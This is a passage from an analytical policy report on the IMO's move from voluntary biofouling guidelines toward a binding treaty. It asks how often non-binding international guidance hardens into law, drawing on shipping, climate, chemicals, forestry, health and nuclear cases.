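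The four associations also want the treaty to let crews clean hulls without capturing the debris when a ship is more than 12 nautical miles from land. They consider the risk to other ecosystems minimal in the open sea, but cite no study for this in their submission. The proposal covers cleaning during a voyage using devices that mostly remove slime, so it need not conflict with Norway's capture rule, which applies to heavier growth. A treaty would still have to define the boundary between the two kinds of cleaning.

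Delegates disagreed about the evidence on cleaning in port. Riviera reports that submissions to PPR 13 raised questions about how well cleaning systems capture, filter and treat waste, and what standards they should meet. Some ports forbid cleaning, and others allow it only under strict conditions, because they fear the release of organisms and chemicals. Norway wants the IMO to write one guideline on testing and approving cleaning systems and another on information about which coatings they suit. Reliable tests might persuade more ports to allow cleaning but could not force them to, and ICS considers port permits to be outside the IMO's jurisdiction.

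The order of drafting was also disputed. Under the IMO's goal-based standards method, states first agree a goal, then "functional requirements" that describe what the rules must achieve, and then the detailed provisions. In an invented example, the goal might be to stop species travelling in sea chests, a functional requirement might be to keep growth there below a stated level between dry-dockings, and a provision might set the inspection interval. ICS insisted on this order because the middle step makes delegates ask whether ships can meet a requirement before they write it into law. It cited the ballast water treaty, whose aims it thought had sometimes gone beyond what the available technology could achieve.

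Four other submissions supported goal-based standards but applied them differently. Norway offered ready-made functional requirements. Canada preferred to analyse where the existing voluntary measures leave gaps, but ICS objected that this could lead people to expect a mandatory rule for every gap. The Republic of Korea and BEMA proposed working on the structure without referring to functional requirements, and China did not specify how to develop functional requirements. According to BIMCO, the correspondence group was instructed to take a goal-based approach but to draft the structure straight after the objectives, with no separate stage for functional requirements. If this account is complete, the instructions adopt the method ICS wanted but omit the safeguard it considered essential.

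### The terms of reference and the timetable

Under the terms of reference, which IMO published in June 2026, PPR must consider provisions on testing, surveys, certification, inspections, record-keeping and enforcement, "as appropriate". It must also take account of the law of the sea and other international agreements, address the possible release of hazardous materials and microplastics, and consider the effects on air pollution, greenhouse gas emissions and underwater noise. The wording is almost the same as in the eight governments' proposal. The terms do not commit PPR to any particular fouling limit, inspection interval or penalty.

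One instruction in these terms is out of date. It requires PPR to recommend by MEPC 86, in 2027, whether the framework should be a standalone instrument or an amendment, but MEPC 84 agreed on a standalone instrument in the same session that it approved the terms. The instruction was already in the December 2024 proposal, and nobody removed it when the decision came a year early. It probably has no practical effect beyond a line in PPR's next report, but a state that prefers an amendment could read it literally and raise the question again.

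The eight governments based their schedule on two earlier treaties. The Hong Kong Convention was adopted four years after the decision to draft binding rules, and the ballast water treaty six years after. They proposed four years for biofouling, divided into two stages. By 2027, PPR would produce a brief outline and decide which elements belong in binding rules and which in guidelines. It would finish the draft in 2028 or 2029.

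| Planned date | Meeting | Work on biofouling |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | PPR 14 | Considers the correspondence group's report |
| Summer 2027 | MEPC 86 | Deadline for PPR's advice on legal form |
| Early 2028 | PPR 15 | Drafting continues |
| Spring and autumn 2028 | MEPC 87 and 88 | Committee can give policy guidance |
| Early 2029 | PPR 16 | Last planned PPR session before the deadline |
| Summer 2029 | MEPC 89 | Deadline for the finished draft |

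This leaves three sessions of PPR, each with other business. Biofouling is one of 19 items on the provisional agenda for PPR 14. Correspondence groups can do much of the drafting, and PPR can ask for extra meetings, but delegates have few chances to settle disagreements face to face. Under the eight governments' plan, the committee would have a draft ready at MEPC 89 and would decide there on the process leading to adoption, which would come later.

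### How much the first premise can claim

The first premise is correct that the IMO began with guidance on biofouling. It is also correct that the IMO is moving to binding law, in the sense that member states have given PPR a mandate to draft a binding instrument, chosen its form and set a deadline. They have not adopted a treaty text and do not yet have a complete draft.

Evac went further before PPR 13, writing that the IMO would regulate hull fouling and that the only open question was how. This fairly describes the mood among the delegations and shipowners who made submissions, and the lack of open opposition from the main shipowner associations makes a treaty more likely. But Evac's statement is still a forecast, and the treaty could stall as the Net-Zero Framework did, even after MEPC had approved a complete legal text.

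A treaty might not make all of the guidelines binding either. PPR still has to decide which parts become duties and which remain advice, and the hardest parts, such as limits on fouling in niche areas, are the most disputed. So far, voluntary guidance on biofouling has come before a decision to negotiate a treaty, but it has not yet become binding.

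## Does non-binding guidance tend to harden?

The second premise is that guidance of this kind tends to harden. Testing it requires examples of guidance that hardened and guidance that did not, and a rule for counting them. The count below includes non-binding standards that recommend that ships, firms or states do something no treaty yet requires. A standard has hardened once states adopt a binding text that covers most of what the standard covers.

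### Eight cases from the IMO

| Subject | First guidance | Binding text adopted | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management | 1989 | 1994 | In force since 1998 |
| Anti-fouling paints | 1990 | 2001 | In force since 2008 |
| Ballast water | 1991 | 2004 | In force since 2017 |
| Ships in polar waters | 2002 | 2014–15 | In force since 2017 |
| Ship recycling | 2003 | 2009 | In force since 2025 |
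| Underwater noise | 2014 | None | Voluntary, in a trial phase |
| Marking of fishing gear | 2018 | None | Voluntary, binding measures planned |
| Black carbon in the Arctic | 2021 | None | Voluntary, binding fuel rule under discussion |

Five of the eight became binding, two through amendments to existing treaties and three through new ones. The International Safety Management Code grew out of 1989 guidelines on how shipping companies should organise safety. States made it mandatory in 1994 by amending SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. The Polar Code began as 2002 guidelines for Arctic waters, which the IMO extended to the Antarctic in 2009. States later made it binding by amending SOLAS and MARPOL. Ballast water, anti-fouling paints and ship recycling each got a new treaty.

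The binding text sometimes went well beyond the guidance. In 1990 MEPC recommended that governments stop the use of paints containing tributyltin, a compound highly toxic to shellfish, on most vessels under 25 metres long. The 2001 treaty banned such paints on ships of all sizes. In other cases, part of the guidance stayed voluntary. The Polar Code, for instance, has both mandatory and advisory chapters.

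The three subjects without a binding text are at different stages. On underwater noise, which disturbs whales and other marine life, MEPC issued guidelines in 2014, revised them in 2023, and then began a three-year trial phase to gather experience. LISCR's *IMO MEPC 84 Meeting Summary* (2026), by the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that in spring 2026 the committee agreed in principle to extend the trial to 2028. Many delegations wanted to start planning future policy immediately. Others wanted to wait until the trial ended, and raised concerns about costs and possible conflicts with energy efficiency. The IMO also plans a study to inform future measures, according to MarineLink's *IMO Urges Nations to Put Policies into Practice* (2026).

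Marked fishing gear is easier to trace to its owner when it is lost or dumped. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), another UN agency, issued the first guidance on marking in 2018. IMO's 2026 action plan on plastic litter includes developing mandatory marking measures under MARPOL, taking the FAO guidelines into account. The plan classes this as a mid-term action, which may have to wait for further research, although the whole plan is meant to be complete by 2030. Meanwhile, MEPC has approved another circular on marking systems.

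Black carbon, the soot from ships' engines, darkens snow and ice and makes them melt faster. In 2021 MEPC urged ships in the Arctic to switch voluntarily to cleaner fuels, and in 2024 it added two more sets of recommendations. Some states now want a binding "polar fuel" rule. LISCR's *IMO PPR 13 Meeting Summary* (2026) records that several delegations saw too little justification for such a rule, because existing Arctic rules already restrict heavy fuel oil. Delegates also disagreed about whether the science was good enough to support mandatory measures. PPR invited new proposals for its next session.

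It is too early to call any of these three a failure. The five successes took between five and thirteen years to go from first guidance to an adopted text, with ballast water the slowest. The noise guidelines are now about thirteen years old, and the other two sets are younger.

### The climate rules that stalled

The IMO's climate strategy has gone further towards binding law than any of those three, and its history shows that the process can fail at a late stage. Member states adopted a first strategy in 2018 and a tougher one in 2023. According to BIMCO (2025), the revision raised the 2050 goal from a 50 per cent cut in emissions to net zero "by or around" that year, and added a 2040 checkpoint of at least 70 per cent below 2008 levels. The strategy called for a technical measure and an economic one to reach these goals but did not specify either. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to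 steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) reports that states passed the net-zero target unanimously, but it was not legally binding.

Part of the strategy had already become binding by then. The 2018 version aimed to cut carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of transport work, by at least 40 per cent by 2030. In 2021 states adopted binding efficiency rules with the same aim, which entered into force in 2022, according to IMO. The Net-Zero Framework, which would put a price on emissions, has stalled.

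#### What the framework would do

The framework would regulate the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel emits per unit of energy. It sets an easier and a harder target for each year. In 2028 a ship would have to cut its fuel's emissions intensity by 4 per cent to meet the easier target and by 17 per cent to meet the harder one. By 2035 the cuts would be 30 and 43 per cent. An owner who misses the easier target would have to buy "remedial units" at $380 each, or use surplus units earned by cleaner ships. One who meets the easier target but misses the harder one would pay $100 a unit. Each unit covers a tonne of emissions.

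A ship that achieves a 10 per cent cut in 2028, for example, would avoid the $380 price but would pay $100 for each tonne by which it missed the harder target. The money would go into an IMO fund to reward the use of very clean fuels and help poorer countries with the transition. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the fund to receive $11–12 billion a year at first.

This was already a compromise. More than 60 countries, led by Pacific island states, had wanted a levy on every tonne of emissions, and ICS had also backed a levy. A group including China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia opposed it and preferred trading in credits. In April 2025, delegates settled on a trading scheme with two price levels, based on a proposal from Singapore. Saudi Arabia then called for a vote, although the IMO normally works by consensus. Gabbatiss gives the result as 63 in favour and 16 against,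 with 25 abstentions. Supporters had 80 per cent of the votes cast, more than the two-thirds needed for adoption.

#### Who opposed it, and why

The 16 votes against came from Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other fossil-fuel producers. The United States did not vote because it had withdrawn from the talks that week, but it soon became the most forceful opponent. In August 2025, four US cabinet members issued the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). They called the framework a global carbon tax on Americans, imposed by an unaccountable UN body. They argued that it would raise energy, transport and cruise costs, benefit China, and exclude fuels in which US industry leads, such as liquefied natural gas. They also warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate".

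Other governments worried about the cost of trade, and some emerging economies had argued that a levy would raise commodity prices and endanger food supplies. A UN Trade and Development study commissioned by the IMO gave this concern some support. It found that every option under discussion would raise shipping costs and reduce global GDP somewhat, though it did not count the benefits of limiting climate change. It also found that the damage would be smallest under a fuel standard combined with a levy of $150–300 a tonne and payments to the poorest countries and small islands. The objection was therefore weaker against a levy whose proceeds went to poorer countries than against carbon pricing in general.

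Some large ship registries objected to the timing and the fund. In spring 2026 Liberia and Panama, together with Argentina, proposed a "more pragmatic" framework, according to Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates* (2026). It would drop payments into the fund and base the emissions targets only on fuels that are affordable and commercially viable. Low-emission fuels are scarce, but leaving them out of the targets until they are cheap would give suppliers less reason to produce them.

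Later, in November 2026, several delegations argued on legal grounds that mandatory contributions of any kind fall outside MARPOL Annex VI (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). If they are right, a carbon price would need a separate treaty, and states would lose the faster amendment procedure that made Annex VI attractive.

Pacific islands had the opposite complaint, that the framework was too weak, and were among the 25 states that abstained in April. Vanuatu's climate minister said the country had moved to "reluctant support" by October.

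#### From approval to the second postponement

States met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. The US government threatened supporters with tariffs and sanctions before and during the meeting. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia also pushed for "explicit" acceptance, which would have required additional steps before the rules took effect. Singapore proposed a one-year delay, and Saudi Arabia called a vote on it. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

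In April, 63 states voted for the framework, and in October, 49 voted against delaying it. The votes were on different questions, and a government could support the framework while wanting more time to win over its opponents. Different states may also have been present. The drop from 63 to 49 therefore doesn't show that fourteen states gave in to US pressure. Many observers blamed the US threats, but concerns about costs in developing countries also played a part, and the available accounts don't show how much each mattered.

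The framework then survived for most of 2026 without gaining enough support. *Progress with Net Zero Framework*, from the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), reports that 55 countries backed it at the spring session and 51 favoured reopening or weakening it. If those statements had been votes, supporters would have had 52 per cent, and a two-thirds majority would have required 71 of the 106. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) describes the framework as largely intact after the September round. In late November a UCL summary again found that most states that spoke preferred it as it stood, but The Maritime Executive's *Ahead of MEPC 85, Little Change in Position on IMO Greenhouse Gas* (2026) notes that the working group finished without an agreed text.

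The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for the adoption session, but the committee continued negotiating that day instead. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote. According to Gao, he reasoned that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work of writing guidelines and setting up certification. The Maritime Executive, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework.

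Delegates left with a three-page outline. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. A single path for cutting emissions would at first replace the two targets, then split into two at an unspecified later date. Shipowners who missed their target could invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into the fund, an idea proposed by a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Those investments could earn a return, so an owner might profit from missing the target. The outline gives no figures for the new emissions limits.

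The rules would now enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Negotiations resume in April 2027, and states could be asked to adopt a text that October. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) quotes Tuvalu's transport minister as saying the country might take "the fight elsewhere", including to the International Court of Justice.

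Opposition to the framework was broader than the "handful of countries" to which World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the deadlock. Fifty-seven states voted for the first delay, and 51 wanted changes in spring 2026. A small group led the resistance, but it could not have blocked adoption on its own if the other states had still supported the framework as they did in April 2025.

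Most of the industry was not trying to stop a global rule. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that, before the December session, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on one. They feared a patchwork of national and regional rules, which is also why shipowners are willing to accept a biofouling treaty. Industry support was not enough to bring governments to agreement in the climate talks.

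The framework would also have been weaker than the voluntary strategy behind it. UCL researchers estimated in 2025 that it would cut emissions to 10 per cent below 2008 levels by 2030, while the strategy calls for at least 20 per cent. A standard can therefore become less ambitious as it hardens, although the anti-fouling treaty went further than the guidance.

### Four cases from outside shipping

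Shipping has a permanent organisation that writes treaties, so its non-binding guidance may harden more often than average. Four well-known cases from other fields give a rough comparison, but they are too few to represent international law as a whole.

Voluntary guidance on trade in hazardous chemicals did become a treaty. In 1989 the FAO and the UN Environment Programme introduced a voluntary system of "prior informed consent" for trade in pesticides and other hazardous chemicals. Each importing country decided whether to accept a listed chemical, and the two agencies circulated these decisions and asked exporting countries to respect them. The Rotterdam Convention, adopted in 1998 and in force since 2004, made the system binding. The treaty took over only part of the earlier guidance. The FAO's wider code of conduct on pesticides, which also covers matters such as advertising and storage,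 is still voluntary.

The forest principles, by contrast, have not led to a global forest treaty in 34 years. Governments had hoped to agree on a treaty in time for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, but the negotiations failed, partly because some developing countries saw a treaty as a threat to their control over their own resources. Governments instead issued a statement of principles with the words "non-legally binding" in its title. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted another instrument on forests, also non-binding. Because the principles were a fallback after an attempt at a treaty, it would be misleading to describe them as the first stage of a plan to reach one.

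The World Health Assembly adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes in 1981. Under the code, governments should stop companies from advertising infant formula to the public and giving free samples to mothers. The Assembly considered making it a binding regulation but chose a recommendation, which had a better chance of wide support. No treaty followed, but many countries wrote provisions of the code into national law. A 2022 status report by the World Health Organization, UNICEF and a network of breastfeeding groups found that 144 of 194 countries had legal measures covering at least some of the code, though only 32 had measures that substantially matched it.

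The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, ask companies to look for human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains and to deal with any they find. In 2014 the Council set up a working group to draft a binding treaty, and states have been negotiating since 2015 without adopting one. Some of the content has become binding law without a treaty. France imposed a similar duty on large companies in 2017, and the European Union adopted a directive on the same subject in 2024.

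### Counting the share that hardened

Five of the eight IMO cases (63 per cent) have led to an adopted binding text. Adding the four cases from other fields makes it six of twelve (50 per cent). Both figures depend heavily on which cases are included.

The eight cases leave out biofouling, greenhouse gases and the transport of plastic pellets, the small beads from which factories make plastic goods. On all three, the IMO has guidance or a strategy and is now negotiating binding rules. It issued recommendations on pellets in 2024, and LISCR reports that PPR is already drafting a mandatory code, although some delegations thought it premature. If all three count as not yet hardened, the share drops to six out of fifteen, or 40 per cent. Counting the climate strategy as hardened because of the 2021 efficiency rules would raise it to 47 per cent.

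#### Guidance that nobody proposed to make binding

Every IMO subject in the count so far has prompted at least some discussion of binding rules, which most guidance never does. The decisions of a single MEPC session give an idea of how much this selection affects the result. LISCR lists 24 texts that the committee adopted or approved in spring 2026, of which two are binding amendments to MARPOL and 22 are non-binding. Two of the 22 concern fishing gear and underwater noise, which are already among the eight cases. Adding the other 20 as separate cases lowers the share that hardened to five out of 28, or 18 per cent.

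That figure is too low, because most of these texts could never meaningfully harden. Sixteen of the 20 explain or help to administer existing treaty rules, or set out ways to measure emissions for use with climate rules. The guidelines on ballast water management plans are one example. Three more are a resolution on shipping in the Gulf, guidelines for training courses and a document on how the IMO's committees organise their work. Without these 19, only the strategy on plastic litter remains of the 20, and the share rises again to five out of nine, or 56 per cent.

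The 2026 texts are also too new to have hardened, so the exercise mainly shows how much the share depends on which documents are counted. Older guidance would be a better test. The IMO's 2009 guidance on avoiding collisions with whales is still voluntary. In spring 2026 delegates considered revising it and invited further proposals. Adding it would make the share five out of ten. A complete search would probably find many more such documents, and ten more would lower the share to one in four.

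Adding only the forgotten failures would create a new bias, because a wider search would also find more successes. The IMO's code on carrying dangerous goods dates from 1965 and became mandatory in 2004. Its code on noise inside ships dates from 1981 and became mandatory in 2014.

#### Adopted or in force

Using entry into force as the test does not change the result today, because all five binding texts in the IMO table are in force, as is the Rotterdam Convention. It would have changed the result in mid-2016. Guidance then existed on only six of the eight subjects, and states had adopted binding texts on five of those six (83 per cent), but only the safety management code and the anti-fouling treaty were in force (33 per cent). Someone assessing the shipping record at that time could have called it excellent or poor, depending on whether they counted adoption or entry into force.

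If national laws also count as hardening, the breast-milk code and the business principles have hardened in some countries, which raises the total to eight of the twelve cases, or 67 per cent. This broader definition may be more relevant to AI, because a national statute can bind a developer without a treaty. It is also easier to meet, since a standard would qualify even if only one country had made it law.

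| What is counted | Hardened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight IMO cases, binding text adopted | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| The same eight, binding text in force | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| With the four cases from other fields | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| The same twelve, national laws also count | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| The twelve plus biofouling, climate and plastic pellets | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Eight IMO cases plus 20 other texts from one MEPC session | 5 of 28 | 18% |
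| The same, without treaty-related and procedural texts | 5 of 9 | 56% |

### Why well-known cases give too high a figure

People usually find examples of hardening by starting with a treaty and looking back at what came before it. This method finds nearly all the guidance that became binding but misses most of the guidance that stayed voluntary, because the latter leaves no treaty to start from. Suppose an organisation issues 100 guidelines and ten become binding. If a writer finds all ten but only five of the other 90, two-thirds of the writer's examples will have hardened, although the true rate is one in ten. Gathering more examples in the same way would not correct the error.

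The eight IMO cases have a milder form of this problem. Three have no binding text, but all three are still on the IMO's agenda because some states want to go further. Guidance that no delegation ever raises again is much harder to find, so the 63 per cent is better treated as the rate for prominent subjects rather than the chance that any given guideline will harden.

There seems to be no systematic study of how often non-binding international standards become binding. Research on soft law mostly examines why states choose it or compares a few selected cases. Abbott and Snidal, for instance, use examples to explain the advantages of softer and harder arrangements, but they do not follow a sample of soft ones to see what became of them. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, uses a random sample of more than 200 international agreements, but all of them were already binding,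 so the sample cannot be used to estimate how much guidance never became binding.

A proper study would begin with a complete list of guidance from a fixed period, such as everything the IMO issued between 1990 and 2005. The IMO numbers its resolutions and circulars, so it should be possible to compile such a list. Before looking at outcomes, the researchers would remove texts that only explain a treaty. They would then follow each remaining text for twenty years and record separately whether states proposed a binding version, adopted it and brought it into force. The hardest step would be deciding how much of a guideline has to reappear in a treaty for the guideline to count as having hardened.

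An overall rate of hardening, even a good one, would not fit every case, because guidance has much better prospects once states have agreed to draft a binding instrument, as they have on biofouling. Negotiators finished a binding instrument on all five IMO subjects where guidance hardened, but they have not yet finished the climate framework, despite having approved a complete draft. A voluntary standard that no government has started turning into law has to be compared with all guidance, including the guidance that never reached the drafting stage, and nobody has counted how much of that there is.

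## Does guidance bring binding rules closer or put them off?

The third premise is that guidelines help lead to an earlier or better treaty. We can't know what the IMO would have done without its 2011 guidelines, so testing the premise means working out how guidance could affect a treaty and then comparing cases.

### Why states choose soft or hard law

Abbott and Snidal argue that governments choose softer forms of agreement when those suit the problem better. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), drawing heavily on Abbott and Snidal, set out the trade-offs in *Hard vs. Soft Law*. A binding commitment is more credible because a state that breaks it risks sanctions or damage to its reputation. It may also require new national laws, which people at home can use to hold their government to its promise. Hard law therefore suits problems where cooperation brings large benefits and cheating would do serious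 harm. But governments bargain longer and harder over binding terms, which are difficult to change later.

Soft law is easier to negotiate than hard law and intrudes less on national sovereignty. Governments can revise it as they learn, which helps when the facts are uncertain, and they may promise more when nobody can hold them to it. Abbott and Snidal accept that governments sometimes intend soft law as a step towards hard law, but write that "often it is preferable on its own terms". In such cases, a guideline that never becomes a treaty hasn't necessarily failed.

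This account makes the third premise harder to prove. If governments choose guidelines because the science is uncertain or because too few of them are willing to be bound, a treaty may follow once the science improves or governments change their minds, whether or not the guidelines contributed. The guidelines would come first in either case, so the order of events alone can't show that they led to the treaty.

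Scholars disagree about how far guidelines can change these conditions. Rationalists, as Shaffer and Pollack call them, explain agreements by the interests states already have, and think soft law helps mainly by producing information. Constructivists believe states form their interests partly through dealing with each other, so years of discussing a guideline might change what governments want.

Also, guidelines are only one way to proceed gradually. Abbott and Snidal describe others, including a binding framework agreement that states add detail to over time, and an agreement among a few states that others join later. A fair test of the third premise would compare guidelines with these options as well as with a complete treaty negotiated at once.

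Other scholars had studied two relationships between soft and hard law. Governments can treat them as alternatives and pick one, or use them as complements, either by writing guidelines that prepare the way for a treaty or by filling in a treaty's details with guidelines afterwards. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) add a third, in which governments use one against the other. For example, a state that dislikes an existing treaty may promote a non-binding text to undermine it. Shaffer and Pollack find this kind of conflict in the debate over humanitarian intervention, where they argue that non-binding statements obscured long-standing rules on the use of force.

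They expect guidelines and treaties to build on each other where powerful states agree. The two are more likely to undermine each other where those states disagree about who should bear the costs, and where each state can take its case to a different international body. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

Biofouling looks cooperative so far, since no major power appears to have campaigned against a treaty. The IMO's climate talks are less cooperative. The United States opposes a mandatory carbon price there and, as Gao reports, has proposed a voluntary reward mechanism. A voluntary scheme offered in place of binding rules is unlikely to lead to them.

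### How guidance can lead to a treaty

Guidelines let firms and officials try out a practice before anyone can be punished for getting it wrong. If an inspection interval proves impractical, the committee can change it without waiting for a treaty amendment to enter into force. But the trial helps treaty drafters only if somebody collects the results, and firms have no duty to report how they applied the guidelines.

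Guidelines can also make a treaty easier to negotiate by establishing a shared vocabulary. Negotiators can't set a limit on fouling until they agree how to measure it, and they can settle such definitions more easily in a guideline because it isn't binding. Once inspectors and cleaning companies use the same terms, treaty negotiators can start from those definitions.

Guidance can lower the cost of complying with a later treaty. A shipowner who already has a management plan and a trained crew would have little more to do under a binding rule, and so has less reason to lobby against it. The owner may even want the rule, because it would impose the same costs on competitors.

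A written standard also makes it easier to show that firms are falling short. Campaigners can count the ships that miss a recommended level and argue that the voluntary approach has failed, whereas without a standard they can only complain that hulls are dirty. This route to a treaty depends on the guidelines working badly, while the previous one depends on many firms following them.

Finally, some governments may turn the guidance into national law, each in its own way. Firms that operate across borders then face several versions of the same rule and may prefer a single global one, as shipowners do on biofouling. This pressure for a global rule arises only if a few governments first act on their own.

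### How guidance can put a treaty off

Adopting guidelines can relieve the pressure to do more. A government that has promised action can point to the new text, and journalists and campaigners may move on to other problems. Writing and revising guidelines also takes up time that delegates and experts could spend drafting a treaty.

Once voluntary guidance exists, opponents of a treaty can argue that the problem is already being addressed. Waiting for the results of a voluntary scheme is easier to defend than doing nothing. On underwater noise, some delegations argued for waiting, and they may well have been right to want more evidence. It is therefore hard to tell whether a delegation that asks for delay is being cautious or trying to block binding rules.

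A weak guideline can also become the most that a treaty will require. Firms buy equipment to meet the published level and resist paying again for a stricter one, and governments that agreed to the first text can present it as a settled compromise. The stricter treaty on anti-fouling paints shows that this doesn't always happen.

If most shipowners follow a guideline, one delegate can conclude that the industry is ready for a binding rule and another that it doesn't need one. Uptake figures are therefore not enough to show whether guidance speeds up or delays a binding rule. That also requires evidence of how governments responded to the figures.

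### Could a biofouling treaty have come sooner?

The guidelines' clearest contribution to the biofouling treaty is the definitions and fouling scale in the 2023 text, which delegates had lacked two years earlier. Norway built its draft treaty requirements on them. Negotiators writing a treaty in 2011 would have had to invent the scale themselves or leave out a measurable limit. A binding treaty with vague duties would still have been fairly soft law by Abbott and Snidal's definition.

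Testing the guidelines was less informative than it could have been because the IMO had no common method for evaluating them in their first two years. Shipowners did run into obstacles, such as ports that refuse permission to clean, and their associations now cite these in asking for a less strict treaty. The owners' experience may therefore make the treaty more workable but also slower to take effect.

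The guidelines' effect on local rules is uncertain. California says its regulations built on the guidelines, so the guidelines helped create some of the differing local rules that shipowners now want a treaty to replace. But the guidelines also gave governments a common model. Without it, local rules might have differed more, and shipowners might have asked for a treaty earlier.

The dates allow a rough estimate of how long the guidelines could have delayed a treaty. If MEPC had chosen a treaty instead of guidelines in 2007, and it had taken four to six years like the sponsors' two model treaties, it would have been adopted between 2011 and 2013. That assumes enough governments were willing, and there is little sign that they were. In 2007 the ballast water treaty was still a decade away from entering into force, which can't have made another treaty on invasive species look attractive.

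The guidelines more plausibly delayed a treaty after 2018, when, according to GloFouling Partnerships, the first set had already proved insufficient. Delegates then spent five years on a new voluntary text. Four years of treaty drafting from 2018 would have ended in 2022, but the current deadline for a draft is 2029. Treaty negotiators would have needed the fouling scale anyway, so some of the five years was not lost. The second round of guidelines may have delayed a treaty by a few years, but the argument that the first round did so is much weaker.

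There is fair evidence that the biofouling guidance will improve the treaty, but no good evidence that it made the treaty come sooner.

### Guidelines and a disaster: the nuclear conventions of 1986

Damage from invasive species builds up slowly, and no single event forced the IMO to act. By contrast, voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents were already in place when a disaster occurred, and governments agreed two treaties within months.

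The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear technology, began working on emergency assistance in 1959. In the mid-1960s its members considered a multilateral agreement but concluded it was out of reach, according to *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006). The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, revived the idea. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that a group of government representatives prepare a convention. The prevailing view, however, was that a convention would take time to negotiate and that advisory texts should come first, possibly as a basis for a later convention. The IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents and exchanging information in 1985.

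The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. On 21 May, the IAEA's board decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, experts from 62 countries produced both drafts within five weeks, by mid-August. States adopted them on 26 September, five months after the accident. The notification treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986 and the assistance treaty on 26 February 1987. The notification treaty now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

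The guidelines probably helped the experts work so fast. The IAEA had drafted its assistance guidelines as provisions that governments could use when negotiating agreements with each other, or accept immediately in an emergency, so much of what a treaty needed was already written. But several neighbouring European countries had also signed bilateral agreements on accidents, so the guidelines weren't the only model.

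Two other nuclear treaties help separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the disaster. One protects nuclear material from theft and sabotage. The IAEA issued recommendations on this in 1972, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took up the idea of a convention in 1975, and states adopted one in 1979. Guidance can therefore lead to a treaty without a disaster like Chernobyl, though here it took seven years, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1987.

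The other treaty, on the safety of nuclear power plants, followed both extensive guidance and the same disaster. By 1986 the IAEA had issued five codes and 55 guides on reactor safety. Governments had heard calls for a binding convention since the 1960s but had preferred to keep the standards advisory. Even after Chernobyl, they updated the codes first, in 1988, and did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until June 1994. It covers only civil power plants on land, and it relies on national reports and review by other parties instead of penalties.

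| Subject | Voluntary text before the treaty | Treaty adopted | Time from Chernobyl to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and sabotage of nuclear material | 1972 | 1979 | Adopted before the accident |
| Assistance after an accident | 1984 | September 1986 | 5 months |
| Notification of accidents | 1985 | September 1986 | 5 months |
| Safety of power plants | 5 codes and 55 guides by 1986 | June 1994 | About 8 years |

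The nature of the duty explains these differences better than the amount of guidance does, since the subject with the most guidance took longest after the accident. Warning neighbours about an accident places little burden on a government, and every country benefits from being warned. Safety rules, however, affect how a country designs and runs its own power stations. Chernobyl explains why governments acted in 1986, and the guidelines help to explain how they finished so quickly on the easier subjects.

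This is still a small set of cases, and it lacks the most informative one, a comparable accident on a subject with no guidance. Frightened governments might have produced much the same two treaties without earlier guidance, perhaps taking a few months longer.

The speed also left gaps. Berthold Moser, in a chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, points out that reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons remained voluntary, and that the assistance treaty didn't define the "radiological emergencies" it covers. The guidelines gave governments something to work from once they wanted a treaty, but there is little sign that the guidelines made them want one. An advocate of starting with guidance would need some other source of pressure for a treaty, preferably one that doesn't depend on a disaster.

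### Planned stages: the code for autonomous ships

On biofouling, the pressure for binding rules came largely from disappointment with the 2011 guidelines, since states had promised only a possible review if the guidelines failed. When the stages are planned, governments instead announce the binding rule at the outset and use the voluntary period to prepare for it.

The IMO is trying this with ships that operate under remote control or without human intervention. Its Maritime Safety Committee, MEPC's counterpart for ship safety, adopted a voluntary code for such cargo ships in May 2026, which took effect on 1 July. The code covers areas including navigation, connectivity, fire safety and remote control centres. A trial, which the IMO calls an "experience-building phase", is meant to show how the code works in practice. The committee would then write a mandatory version and make it binding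 through a new chapter of SOLAS.

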